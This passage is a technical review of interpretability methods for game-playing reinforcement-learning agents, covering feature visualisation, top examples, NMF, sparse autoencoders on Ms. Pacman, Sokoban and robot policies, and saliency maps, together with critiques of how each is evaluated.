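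Rupprecht and colleagues also found a flaw in the Seaquest agent. When they searched for frames in which a particular action had a high value, many showed an almost empty oxygen meter. Low oxygen is a good reason to move up, but the meter was also low in frames for all the other actions, which suggested that the agent had not learned to surface. They then watched it play and found that suffocation was its main cause of death. They found another flaw in a driving agent trained in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully. Its low-value images contained cars and traffic lights but never an imminent collision with a person. The agent ran people over in a version of the simulator with distracted pedestrians.

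These are correct predictions about behaviour, which most feature visualisation on agents does not provide. But realistic images are not evidence that the agent understands the game, because the realism comes from the decoder. The decoder also produced reasonable frames for a DQN agent that had failed to learn any meaningful policy in Montezuma's Revenge. Rupprecht and colleagues used the method to find situations that an agent rates highly or poorly, which doesn't explain what individual hidden units detect, as activation maximisation is meant to do.

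The decoder also depends on the frames in its training data, so it is unlikely to depict a room that the agent never visits. It doesn't simply copy those frames, though, since 73 per cent of the generated samples differed clearly from the nearest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. This shows that the images are new, but not that the game could produce them.

### Generating sequences for an agent with memory

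A single generated frame isn't enough to visualise a feature of a recurrent agent. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues point out in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization* that an agent can also use its surroundings as a memory. If it switches on a light, it can later see from the light that it has already pressed the switch. The first action affects the later activation through the game, and gradients can't pass through most game code.

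Chiswick and colleagues trained a second network to simulate CoinRun and connected it to a recurrent agent whose weights they kept fixed. At each step, the agent receives a simulated frame and chooses an action, and the simulator produces the next frame. Gradients can pass through the whole chain, so an optimiser can adjust the latent vector that determines how the sequence unfolds. The researchers generated sequences in which the value is high, low, rising or falling, sequences that lead to specific actions, and sequences that strongly activate one unit of the hidden state.

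*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about this approach, reports that most individual hidden units remained hard to interpret. Sequences that activated directions involving many units looked more meaningful, but the draft has a placeholder where it should say what those directions represent. In an intervention, whenever the hidden state moved in a direction associated with saws, the researchers instead moved it in the direction associated with boxes, which are safe to land on. The altered agent jumped onto saws much more often, as expected if the interpretation is correct, but the draft gives no figures for the size or reliability of the effect.

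Even for CoinRun, the researchers had to simplify the simulator's task by replacing the backgrounds with plain black, and the simulated game sometimes continued after the character reached the coin. CaveFlyer, another Procgen game, seemed too difficult for a simulator of that size. In the simulation, the agent always took its most probable action, so the sequences leave out anything it does only occasionally.

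Research on optimised images has continued for classifiers. *VITAL* (2025) matches the distribution of real images to try to make optimised images easier to understand. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed regularisers may introduce biases, and that existing methods based on text-guided image generators lose information when they describe an image in words. It proposes a method that avoids this step. No one seems to have tried any of these methods on a game-playing agent in 2025 or 2026. Some would need changes, because the statistics of game frames differ from those of photographs. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses a technique that fixes how much coarse and fine detail an image contains and optimises only how that detail is arranged. A researcher could set those amounts from a sample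 of game frames.

### Looking through real frames

Feature visualisation with real frames needs no optimisation. Such and colleagues record an agent's observations, pass them through its network and store one filter's activation map for each. They sort the maps by their highest value, locate that value on each map and cut out the part of the frame that the filter covers there. A filter in the third layer of the usual Atari network covers 36×36 pixels, or 18 per cent of the screen.

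With this tool, they confirmed the best-known example of an interpretable unit in an Atari agent. In a video that showed a Seaquest agent's activations alongside the game, the brightest unit in the third convolutional layer had seemed to follow the submarine, and the patches that activated this unit most did contain submarines. The agent had learned with Ape-X, a relative of DQN. They found no such unit in agents trained with two evolutionary algorithms, which change the weights at random and keep what works, and the activity in those agents seemed more spread out.

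In the first layer of a Rainbow agent, one filter always responded most strongly at the same place on the screen, which may give later layers a fixed point from which to locate objects. Another filter responded to blinking. In Seaquest, the oxygen meter and the submarine both blink when the oxygen is about to run out, so a simple detector for change over time picks up something important to the game.

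For CoinRun, the designers sampled a few thousand frames at long intervals and used NMF to reduce the third convolutional layer to 16 directions. They labelled each direction by hand after looking at the patches that activated it most. The labels include a coin, a saw, the left edge of a box, a step and several ends of platforms. Four of the 16 labels contain an "or", such as "agent or enemy moving right", and one of those four ends in a question mark. Most directions therefore had a fairly clear meaning, although optimisation had produced only clouds of colour for the same layer. The network did have interpretable features, but optimisation had failed to show them. However, the designers knew the game well, so their labels alone don't show that other people would have chosen the same ones.

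Another version of the method takes position into account. For each screen position, it finds the frame with the strongest activation there. It then combines the matching patches into one picture the size of the screen and makes weak responses transparent. A limit on how often the same frame can appear keeps the picture varied. For the direction that responds to both coins and the velocity square, the picture shows coins on the right and white squares in the top left corner.

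### What real frames leave open

When a unit's top examples all contain the same two things, the examples can't show which one the unit responds to. *Learned Features* also raises this problem. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so a unit whose top examples all contain both may detect coins, walls, or the end of the level. The ambiguity matters for more than labelling the unit, because CoinRun agents can keep heading for the end of the level after researchers move the coin elsewhere.

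Top examples can also exaggerate a minor influence. One of the 16 directions is labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and all its examples contain saws, but during play it often responds to platforms with no saw on them. For example, suppose a unit's activation is 1.0 for a platform plus 0.2 for a saw. If 5 per cent of 2,000 frames with platforms also contain a saw, those 100 frames score 1.2 and the rest score 1.0. The top 100 examples then all contain saws, even though the platform accounts for five sixths of the activation in each. Sampling frames from the middle of the activation range as well as the top would reveal the response to platforms without saws.

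In principle, optimised images should be better than real frames at showing whether a feature responds to the coin or to the wall that appears with it, because the search should add a wall only if the wall raises the activation. Since optimised images don't work on CoinRun, the next best option is to change the game. A researcher can build a level with a coin but no wall, or remove the saw from a platform, and see whether the activation falls.

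### How well feature visualisation works on classifiers

Feature visualisation looks worse on agents than on classifiers partly because people tend to overestimate how much optimised images reveal about a classifier. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that an optimised image can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs.

They built a new unit in Inception-V1 from two existing ones, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to doughnuts. A small added classifier distinguishes photographs from optimised images, which is easy because the optimisation starts from noise. It suppresses the doughnut signal for photographs and the feather signal for optimised images. The new unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but feature visualisation shows a doughnut. Adding such circuits to the whole last layer scrambled all its visualisations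 but reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With another technique, they made all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 produce almost the same image without changing the network's accuracy.

Such a circuit is unlikely in an ordinary network, but Geirhos and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in the original Inception-V1. They optimised an image for each label and compared its activations in every layer with those of real photographs with that label. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for optimised images differed from those for matching photographs about as much as the activations for unrelated photographs did. The similarity rose only in the last third. An image optimised for "cat" can therefore produce a strong "cat" output through different intermediate activations from those of a cat photograph. This resembles the proposed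 explanation for CoinRun, in which a filter works properly on game frames but unpredictably on other images.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the problem is general. Suppose you know a unit's minimum and maximum activations, f_min and f_max, and the images that produce them. If you always guess the midpoint for other images, your error never exceeds (f_max − f_min)/2. Without strong additional knowledge about the unit, no other use of this information guarantees a smaller worst-case error, because very different functions can share the same highest and lowest points. Top examples from real data are also extreme points, so a similar objection applies to them.

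That claim concerns the worst case, and people do learn something from optimised images in practice. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants studied optimised images for a unit and then predicted how strongly it would respond to photographs. They were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants who instead studied photographs that strongly activated the unit were more accurate, faster and more confident. Accuracy fell to 65 per cent when participants had only a single optimised image to study.

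Zimmermann and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a larger scale with nine classifiers. They showed each participant 18 reference images for a unit, half with very high and half with very low activations, and then asked which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Across more than 130,000 responses, real photographs were more helpful references than optimised images for all seven networks where the experiment compared the two. Participants who saw real photographs answered about 80 per cent correctly. The other two networks were vision transformers, which have a different design from convolutional networks. Participants saw only photographs for these two because there was no generally accepted way to optimise images for them. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

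This was the easiest version of the task, because the two photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used photographs with activations around the 99th percentile, which is still very high. Participants who had seen real photographs did much worse on these, and those who had seen optimised images did little better than guessing. So even on classifiers, the method mostly helps people recognise a unit's most extreme inputs.

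People can use optimised images to predict what a classifier's units will do, though only in easy cases. Nobody has found a use for the coloured clouds that optimisation produces for the CoinRun agent. Real examples work better than optimised images on both kinds of network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining them with other methods, such as real examples. For an agent like CoinRun's, there is little reason to start with optimised images.

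Real frames from agents have not been tested in a comparable way. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the CoinRun agent's 144 convolutional channels would cost about $500, and participants who had never played the game couldn't rely on prior knowledge of what should matter in it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses another measure that could be adapted: participants describe a feature in their own words, and a program scores how well the description matches the images that the feature responds to. No published study seems to have applied either method to a game-playing agent.

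## Dictionary learning and matrix factorisation on agents' activations

A unit's top examples give it a clear label only if the unit has one meaning. If it has several, a researcher can look for directions that each have one meaning and label those instead. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) condenses a layer into fewer directions than it has channels, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) expands it into more. Both methods have found readable features in game-playing agents. But in the two agents where these features can be compared with single channels, the channels already contained roughly the same features.

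### Superposition

The usual explanation for units with mixed meanings is superposition. Suppose a layer has two units, and the network needs to represent three features. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). The next layer can detect a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and adding up the products. This gives 1 for the first feature and −1/2 for each of the others, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves 1 for the first feature and 0 for the rest. If the first two features are present together, the activations add up to (1/2, √3/2), and the same calculation gives 1/2 for each of them instead of 1. This interference between features matters little if they rarely occur together.

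Neither unit represents a single feature in this scheme. The second is positive for one feature, negative for another and zero for the third. Finding the three directions avoids the confusion of labelling units one at a time.

It is unclear how much game-playing agents rely on superposition. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) assumes that a network controlling a robot represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so that each coordinate mixes parts of many. Superposition is less necessary in the CoinRun agent. Its third convolutional layer has 32 channels, the game has only about ten kinds of object, and a convolutional layer doesn't need a separate feature for each place where an object might appear. On the other hand, most of these objects are absent from most places on the screen, so they can share channels with little interference.

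### NMF on the CoinRun agent

The CoinRun agent's designers applied NMF to a table Z of activations, with positions as rows and channels as columns. The first pooling step halves the 64×64 grid, so a frame contributes up to 1,024 rows. NMF approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones,

Z ≈ W·F, with every entry of W and F at least 0

and chooses W and F to minimise the total squared error. Each row of F is a direction, a fixed mix of channels. Each row of W gives the amount of each direction at one position. Because nothing can be negative, directions can only add to each other. A position where a coin touches a wall comes out as some coin plus some wall, whereas a method that allows negative weights might use a direction such as "coin minus wall", which is harder to label. The method ignores location, so shuffling the rows of Z would not change the directions.

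The designers found that NMF worked even better on attributions than on activations. They used integrated gradients to divide each frame's value estimate among the layer's activations, which gave them a second table of the same shape. Attributions can be negative, so they split each row into its positive and negative parts and stacked the two. For example, the row (+0.3, −0.1) becomes the rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.1). Each direction then shows which channels affect the value together, whether they raise or lower it.

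When the attributions were reduced to four directions, the labels were a saw, a coin, an enemy moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. The first four of the 16 directions from activations were a short wall, the velocity square or the left edge of the screen, a long wall, and the left end of a platform. The comparison is slightly unfair, because factorising the activations into exactly four directions might have produced a different set, but there is good reason to expect a difference. Suppose a wall channel has an activation of 1 at 100 positions, each of which contributes 0.001 to the value, and a saw channel has an activation of 1 at two positions, each of which contributes 0.05. Leaving out the wall channel adds 50 times as much squared error as leaving out the saw channel in a table of activations, but only a fiftieth as much in a table of attributions.

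Attribution to the value may still miss channels that matter mainly to the choice of action. The method also works worse on unusual frames. When the network mistook the crouching character for a saw, for example, much of the attribution lay outside all the NMF directions, and the designers had to display it as a separate "residual". They suggest this happens because the factorisation weights every frame equally, so rare frames hardly influence it.

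With both tables, each direction was close to a single channel. NMF had therefore mostly picked out the relevant channels of the layer, and those channels were interpretable on their own. This is some evidence against heavy superposition in that layer, but it is not very strong, because a factorisation with fewer directions than channels cannot find more features than channels. It would miss any extra features spread thinly over many channels.

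The network's design probably helped too. Its designers say that reducing the number of convolutional layers made the most difference, because it concentrated the object detectors in one layer instead of spreading them over several and mixing them with less readable features. The fourth and fifth layers still seemed to combine objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

### NMF on AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, is a harder test. Its chess network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 channels on an 8×8 grid that lines up with the board. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) mainly tested whether the network represents concepts that chess players already use. They added NMF because testing for known concepts can't reveal new ones.

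They ran the network on 10,000 positions, which gave 640,000 rows per block, and reduced each block's 256 channels to 36 directions, for a total of 720 across 20 blocks. They showed each direction's weights as shading on the board for 50 random positions.

Some of the maps were easy to interpret. In the first block, one direction marked squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away and towards the upper right. Similar directions covered more of the board in later blocks, which makes sense because each filter sees only neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to follow a bishop across the board. In the third block, another direction seemed to show how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would be useful for working out exchanges. Another appeared to mark good moves for the current player, such as capturing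 an undefended queen.

Most directions in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of directions, that activations may no longer correspond to the square at the same position, or that the features may be too complex to understand without first understanding earlier layers. They also say that their interpretations fit most of the displayed positions but would need quantitative tests, ideally by changing the input, to be definitive.

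In the same study, they examined single activations by calculating their covariance with each part of the input,

cov(z, x) = E[z·x] − E[z]·E[x]

over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. Here z is the activation, x is 1 if a given piece is on a given square and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over positions. Some first-block activations turned out to respond to pieces that could move diagonally over a long distance, and others to pieces that could do so along a row or column. So some of AlphaZero's channels are readable without NMF as well, though McGrath and colleagues don't measure which of the two gives clearer features. The covariance has its own pitfall. One activation that detects a pattern of pieces near the centre also appeared to be associated with rooks in the corners, merely because that pattern occurs mostly in openings, when the rooks haven't moved yet.

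### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot-controlling networks, gives the equations for a common type of SAE. From a layer's activations h, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(W_enc·(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

a = TopK(z, k)

ĥ = W_dec·a + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a constant b_dec from the activations, calculates one weighted sum for each dictionary entry, and replaces negative results with zero. The second line keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. The third line, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the kept entries, which are columns of W_dec, each multiplied by the entry's value. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

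The top-k step prevents the SAE from just copying the layer and learning nothing. It allows only a few entries to be active for each input, so training favours entries that match things that appear occasionally, such as a coin. Older SAEs instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries' activations. This also makes most activations zero, but it shrinks the others, so the reconstruction is systematically too small.

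The top-k rule can leave some entries unused, which researchers call dead features. An entry that never ranks among the k largest has no effect on the error, so training on that error doesn't change it, and it may never activate again. A common remedy is an extra training term that makes dead entries reconstruct whatever the live ones missed.

### A dictionary for Ms. Pacman

*Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) applied SAEs to agents that learned the Atari game Ms. Pacman entirely from reward. The player collects pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, which she can eat for a short time after picking up a power-up. DuPlessie trained 24 DQN agents for 20,000 games each. Each agent had fewer than 880,000 parameters and no memory, and chose an action every fifth frame. Their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411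 points.

Each trained agent then played another 20,000 games to provide data for its own SAE. These games used sticky actions, with a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action, but no fully random actions, which kept the data close to ordinary play. Each SAE took its input from a layer of 512 units near the end of the network and had 2,048 dictionary entries, of which 50 could be active at once.

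When DuPlessie checked the dictionary entries over 2,500 games, roughly 70 to 85 per cent never activated. Earlier work had found that dead and nearly dead entries could make up 10 to 50 per cent of a dictionary in some contexts. In 17 of the 24 SAEs, fewer than 512 entries were alive, so the live part of the dictionary was smaller than the layer, although the full dictionary was four times as large.

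The share of dead entries also affects how often the live ones activate. With 50 of 2,048 entries active on each frame, the average entry is active on 2.4 per cent of frames. If 80 per cent are dead, only about 410 entries are live, and the average live one is active on about 12 per cent of frames. DuPlessie considers entries unlikely to be interpretable if they are active on more than roughly 10 per cent of inputs or less than roughly 0.1 per cent. The average live entry would therefore exceed the upper limit, and at least 500 entries would have to be live to bring the average to 10 per cent or less.

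An average can hide a lot of variation. If 30 of the 410 live entries were active on every frame, the other 380 would share the remaining 20 places and each be active on about 5 per cent of frames. DuPlessie's activation frequencies show many live entries between the two limits. After looking at several of them, DuPlessie judged most of the entries in that range interpretable, though a large minority were not. An entry counted as interpretable if it activated in similar situations and affected the agent's choices in a way that made sense there. The paper gives no exact count, and no second person rated the entries.

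#### Why so many entries were dead

One possible explanation is that the game doesn't require many features. DuPlessie suggests that the number of live entries may approximate the "true" number needed. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) provides some indirect support. Norton trained agents whose convolutional layers kept their initial random weights, so only the dense layers could learn. For Pong, these agents used between 1 and 11 of the 64 units in the first dense layer, compared with 19 to 26 for Breakout and about 42 for Space Invaders. Removing the active units reduced play to the level of random actions.

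Agents with ordinary, trainable convolutional layers used 55 to 64 of the 64 units in Pong. They used 51 units in the next dense layer, but its participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions the activity occupies, was only about 3.6. So nearly all units can be active even though the layer's activity varies in only a few ways. An SAE on such a layer might need few entries for the same reason, although Ms. Pacman is a more complicated game than Pong.

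The other explanation is that the SAEs trained poorly. DuPlessie describes no step for reviving dead entries. One entry, feature 63, also suggests that the dictionaries left some features unseparated. It activates on 0.56 per cent of frames, in two kinds of situation. In the more common one, it encourages the agent to move up and to the right, towards a power-up in the corner. In the other, it encourages moving right and discourages moving left and, weakly, moving up, perhaps so that the agent can eat a ghost. SAE researchers usually take an entry with two meanings as a sign that the dictionary is too small, but this dictionary had well over a thousand unused entries. DuPlessie does not settle which explanation is right.

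The two situations may be more alike for the agent than for a human observer, since both call for going right in the upper part of the maze. The network estimates the value of each action, and this layer is close to the output, so it may group situations by what they imply for those values. Varying the agent's position while keeping the ghosts fixed, or the reverse, would show which parts of the scene the entry depends on.

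Feature 748 is clearer. It activates on 7.97 per cent of frames, most strongly when the player leaves the bottom right corner after picking up a power-up. When DuPlessie removed it from the activations, the agent valued moving down or right more highly. With the feature in place, the agent tends to move up or left, where more pellets remain. Removing a feature gives better evidence of what it does than labelling it from its top examples alone.

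#### Live entries and score

DuPlessie also compared the number of live entries in each agent's SAE with how well the agent played. Agents with a moderate number did better on average than those with very few or very many. A quadratic curve accounted for a third of the variation in score (R² = 0.332, adjusted R² = 0.268, p = 0.0146).

That p-value comes from an F-test of the whole curve against a flat line. The claim that a middle range is best depends on whether the curve fits better than a sloping straight line, which the F-test doesn't check. The sample is also small, and DuPlessie had expected agents with more live entries to play better, so the curved shape needs confirmation on new agents.

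Even if the relationship is reliable, it doesn't establish that the number of live entries measures the quality of an agent's internal features. A weak agent probably dies early and sees fewer situations, so fewer entries may activate because its frames vary less. Running all 24 networks on the same recorded frames and training new SAEs on the results would remove this difference.

### Dictionary entries against single channels in Sokoban

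DuPlessie assumed that individual units would not be interpretable and didn't compare them with the SAE entries. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on an agent trained by reward to solve Sokoban puzzles.

The agent's recurrent layers have 32 channels for each square of the 10×10 board. Taufeeque and colleagues trained SAEs on these 32 numbers, one square at a time, so each feature produces a map of the board. They tried dictionaries 16, 32 and 64 times as large as the layer, with between 4 and 16 features active at once. They kept the SAEs that explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in the activations and had features that looked interpretable.

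They then measured how well single entries and single channels detected seven concepts. A detector's precision is the share of its positive answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines the two,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and is high only if both are high. The table shows the scores for six of the concepts, with the score for the channel that indicates a move down calculated from its precision and recall.

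| Concept | Single channel, F1 | SAE entry, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target square | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Target or box not yet solved | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Target with a box on it | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| Next move is down | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 |

For the four possible moves, the SAE entries scored 5.9 points lower on average. Every interpretable feature that Taufeeque and colleagues found with the SAEs was also present in a single channel. Linear probes, which could combine all the channels, detected the next move only about as well as the best single channel.

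The SAE entries did worse than the channels mainly on recall. The entry for moving left had a precision of 96.1 per cent, compared with 85.5 for the channel, but it found only 63.2 per cent of the cases, compared with 84.6. Top-k may be partly responsible, because an entry appears only if it ranks among the eight strongest. The dictionary may also divide "left" among several entries, each covering some of the cases. If so, comparing one entry with one channel underestimates the dictionary, and testing a small group of entries would be fairer.

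One channel carries two of these concepts, with positive values for unsolved targets and boxes and negative values for solved targets. The SAE, whose entries can't be negative, gives each concept its own entry. But a person could easily see the same distinction from the signs on the channel's map.

The comparison includes only concepts that people recognised in the maps, so the SAEs may contain other useful features that nobody has identified. More worryingly, none of the SAE features that Taufeeque and colleagues list corresponds to the directions in which the agent will later push its boxes. These directions are the most important part of its plan, and probes that read all three layers can predict them. The SAEs received activations from one layer and one square at a time, so they couldn't combine information that the network spreads over several layers or squares.

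For this agent, the SAE's features were slightly worse detectors than the channels, and there were more of them to inspect, at least 512 per layer instead of 32. A dictionary is more likely to be useful if single channels don't make sense, or if the layer has too many of them to inspect. The type of network also matters. In a convolutional layer followed by ReLU, each channel passes through the nonlinearity separately, so there is some reason for features to line up with channels. There is no comparable reason for the main activations of a transformer, the design behind most language models, to line up with individual coordinates.

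### A transformer that has to guess the rule

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The board has nine objects of different shapes, colours and positions, and the agent has to put each one in the correct one of four buckets. One of two rules applies in each episode, and no shape goes in the same bucket under both. Squares, for instance, go in bucket 2 under the first rule and bucket 0 under the second. The agent isn't told which rule applies, but it is told whether each move is correct, and its input includes up to eight previous rounds.

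The agent first learned to imitate successful moves generated by a program, mainly so that it would produce valid moves. At the end of this stage, it chose the expected bucket 57.6 per cent of the time. It then trained on 10,000 episodes with an actor-critic method that used the game's feedback as reward. The trained agent often starts by assuming one rule and switches to the other if its first move fails, which is close to the best possible strategy.

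Tan and colleagues trained their SAE on the activations at the points where the agent makes a decision. Their training objective has an unusual extra term,

L = ‖ĥ − h‖² + β·Σz + α·‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The first two terms are the reconstruction error and the usual sparsity penalty. The third is smaller when a linear function G can better predict the agent's action scores ℓ from the active entries z. With α = 0.1, the loss directly trains the SAE to represent the agent's actions, so its success in doing so is expected.

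Some dictionary entries have clear descriptions. One activates when the agent begins an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time, as you'd expect from a guess between two rules. Another activates when the agent correctly puts a square in bucket 2.

For a more systematic test, Tan and colleagues selected all entries with a precision of at least 80 per cent for a given shape or bucket and measured how many of the relevant decisions activated at least one of them. The groups covered 78.5 per cent of decisions for shapes and all decisions for buckets. But their combined precision was only 72.2 per cent for shapes and 51.3 per cent for buckets, because the entries had different false positives, which add up across the group. When at least one entry in a bucket's group is active, the agent is choosing a different bucket almost half the time. The selection rule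 also sets no minimum number of activations, so an entry that activates only once, on the right kind of decision, has perfect precision.

These numbers concern which shape and bucket the agent chooses, so they don't directly test whether an entry represents the hidden rule. The study also doesn't report a comparison with single coordinates of the transformer, which would have been interesting because an SAE should have the greatest advantage in this kind of network.

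### Imitators and robots

Much of the research on SAEs and board games uses transformers trained to predict the next move in recorded games of chess or Othello, and related work uses transformers trained to produce paths through mazes. Researchers know the true state of the board, so they can check whether a dictionary entry matches, for instance, a knight on a certain square. But these models learn to continue sequences instead of maximising reward, and they don't generate their own training data. Good results on them show that dictionaries can recover the state of a game, but not that dictionaries work on an agent that had to learn which states are worth reaching. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) is closer to the present question. It applies SAEs to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, and looks for concepts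 in its planned sequences of moves as well as in single positions.

In 2026, several groups applied SAEs to networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. These networks learn mainly by imitating demonstrations and don't play games, but they do act in an environment where a small error can affect everything that follows. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested its SAEs by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and letting the network control a simulated robot. The table shows some of the results for two networks, OpenVLA and π0.5.

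| Network and layer | Variance explained | Entries alive | Success, original activations | Success, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 94.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 8.0% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision and language part, layer 11 | 96.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action part, layer 5 | 99.7% | 14.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

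In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE explains 99.9% of the variance, but the robot never completes a task when the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction. OpenVLA chooses each component of a movement from 256 discrete steps, and Jin and colleagues explain that small errors can shift these choices and build up over time. Robots that failed a task often stopped moving and stayed still because the camera image no longer changed. π0.5 outputs continuous movements and tolerates the errors much better.

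The table also suggests that the dead entries in Ms. Pacman may have a cause other than a missing revival step. Jin and colleagues included a training term to revive dead entries, but only 3.1 per cent of the 32,768 entries in layer 16 were alive. That is about 1,000 live entries, fewer than the layer's 4,096 coordinates. The share of live entries is also a poor guide to whether the SAE preserves what the network needs, since the action part of π0.5 worked well with only 14.8 per cent alive.

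DuPlessie describes the Ms. Pacman SAEs as modelling the layer extremely well but does not report game scores for agents that play with reconstructed activations. Testing this would be easy, and similar to how Rupprecht and colleagues had Atari agents play from reconstructed frames. If scores fell, the dictionary would be missing something important, even if its entries were readable.

An edit to a single feature doesn't have to include the reconstruction error. Jin and colleagues change the selected entries from z to z′ and add only the resulting difference to the original activations,

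h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

where Dec is the decoder. Whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in place. With edits of this kind, suppressing individual features in OpenVLA measurably reduced its success rate, whereas the vision and language part of π0.5 hardly responded to changes in single features. So even a dictionary that reconstructs a layer well enough for normal behaviour may not provide single features that control it.

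### How to tell whether a dictionary is any good

Researchers also disagree about how to evaluate SAEs on language models, where SAEs are most widely used. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) questions the standard tests. It cites a comparison of SAEs with random baselines and a paper reporting that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Both concerns apply to game-playing agents. For example, if a second SAE trained on the same Ms. Pacman frames with a different random initialisation had no feature like feature 748, that feature would look more like a product of the first SAE's training than a part of the agent.

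A random baseline matters because a large dictionary offers many chances to find a feature that looks meaningful. In a layer that already responds to ghosts and power-ups, a person could probably label the top examples for some of 2,048 random directions. None of the studies of SAEs on Ms. Pacman, Sokoban or the Game of Hidden Rules reports a comparison between SAE features and random directions. For an agent as small as CoinRun's, raters who don't know which directions are random could make this comparison in an afternoon. The 32 channels of the agent's third layer could serve as a second baseline.

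## Saliency maps and attribution under test

Labelled channels and dictionary entries show what a network represents, and attribution is meant to show which of those things affected its output on a particular frame. Many papers on Atari agents include saliency maps. The few researchers who have tested such maps found them useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but unreliable as evidence for those hypotheses.

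### Three ways to build a map

The simplest saliency map uses the same kind of gradient as activation maximisation. For a value estimate V(x), it assigns ∂V/∂x to each pixel of the frame x. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map, but the map shows only how V responds to tiny changes in the pixels. If V has levelled off, so that making a coin slightly brighter would not change V, the coin is blank on the map even though removing it would lower V a lot.

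Grad-CAM, a popular method for classifiers, applies gradients to a convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If A_k(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, and y is the output to explain, each channel gets one weight, the average gradient over all N positions:

w_k = (1/N) · Σ ∂y/∂A_k(p), summed over p

map(p) = ReLU( Σ w_k · A_k(p) ), summed over k

Grad-CAM's averaging over positions suits a classifier, because an object's class doesn't depend on where it is in the image. The averaging is riskier in CoinRun, where one combination of channels responds both to coins on the right and to the velocity square in the top left corner. If the coins and the square affect the output differently, a single weight can't describe both effects. The ReLU also removes everything that lowers the output, so a Grad-CAM map of the value estimate V would leave out a saw that the character is about to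 hit. A researcher would need a second map, for −V, to see the saw.

Perturbation methods skip gradients and measure what happens when part of the frame changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced the best-known version for agents because they found gradient maps generally poor. They blur a small region around pixel (i, j):

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + blur(I) ⊙ M

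Here I is the current frame, ⊙ multiplies matching pixels, and M is a soft-edged spot, close to 1 at (i, j) and fading to 0 over a few pixels. If (i, j) is the position of the ball in Pong, the blur makes the ball's exact position uncertain without drawing a new object, whereas a grey square would add edges of its own. The saliency of the region is the squared change in the output,

S_policy(i, j) = ½ · ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

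S_value(i, j) = ½ · (V(I) − V(I′))²

where u is the list of scores, one per action, that the network turns into probabilities. They blur around every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80×80 frame needs 256 altered copies.

Squaring removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the value. The policy formula can also assign saliency to a region that has no effect on the agent's behavior, because adding the same amount to every action's score changes u but not the action probabilities. For example, if blurring a region raises each of six scores by 1, the region's saliency is 3.

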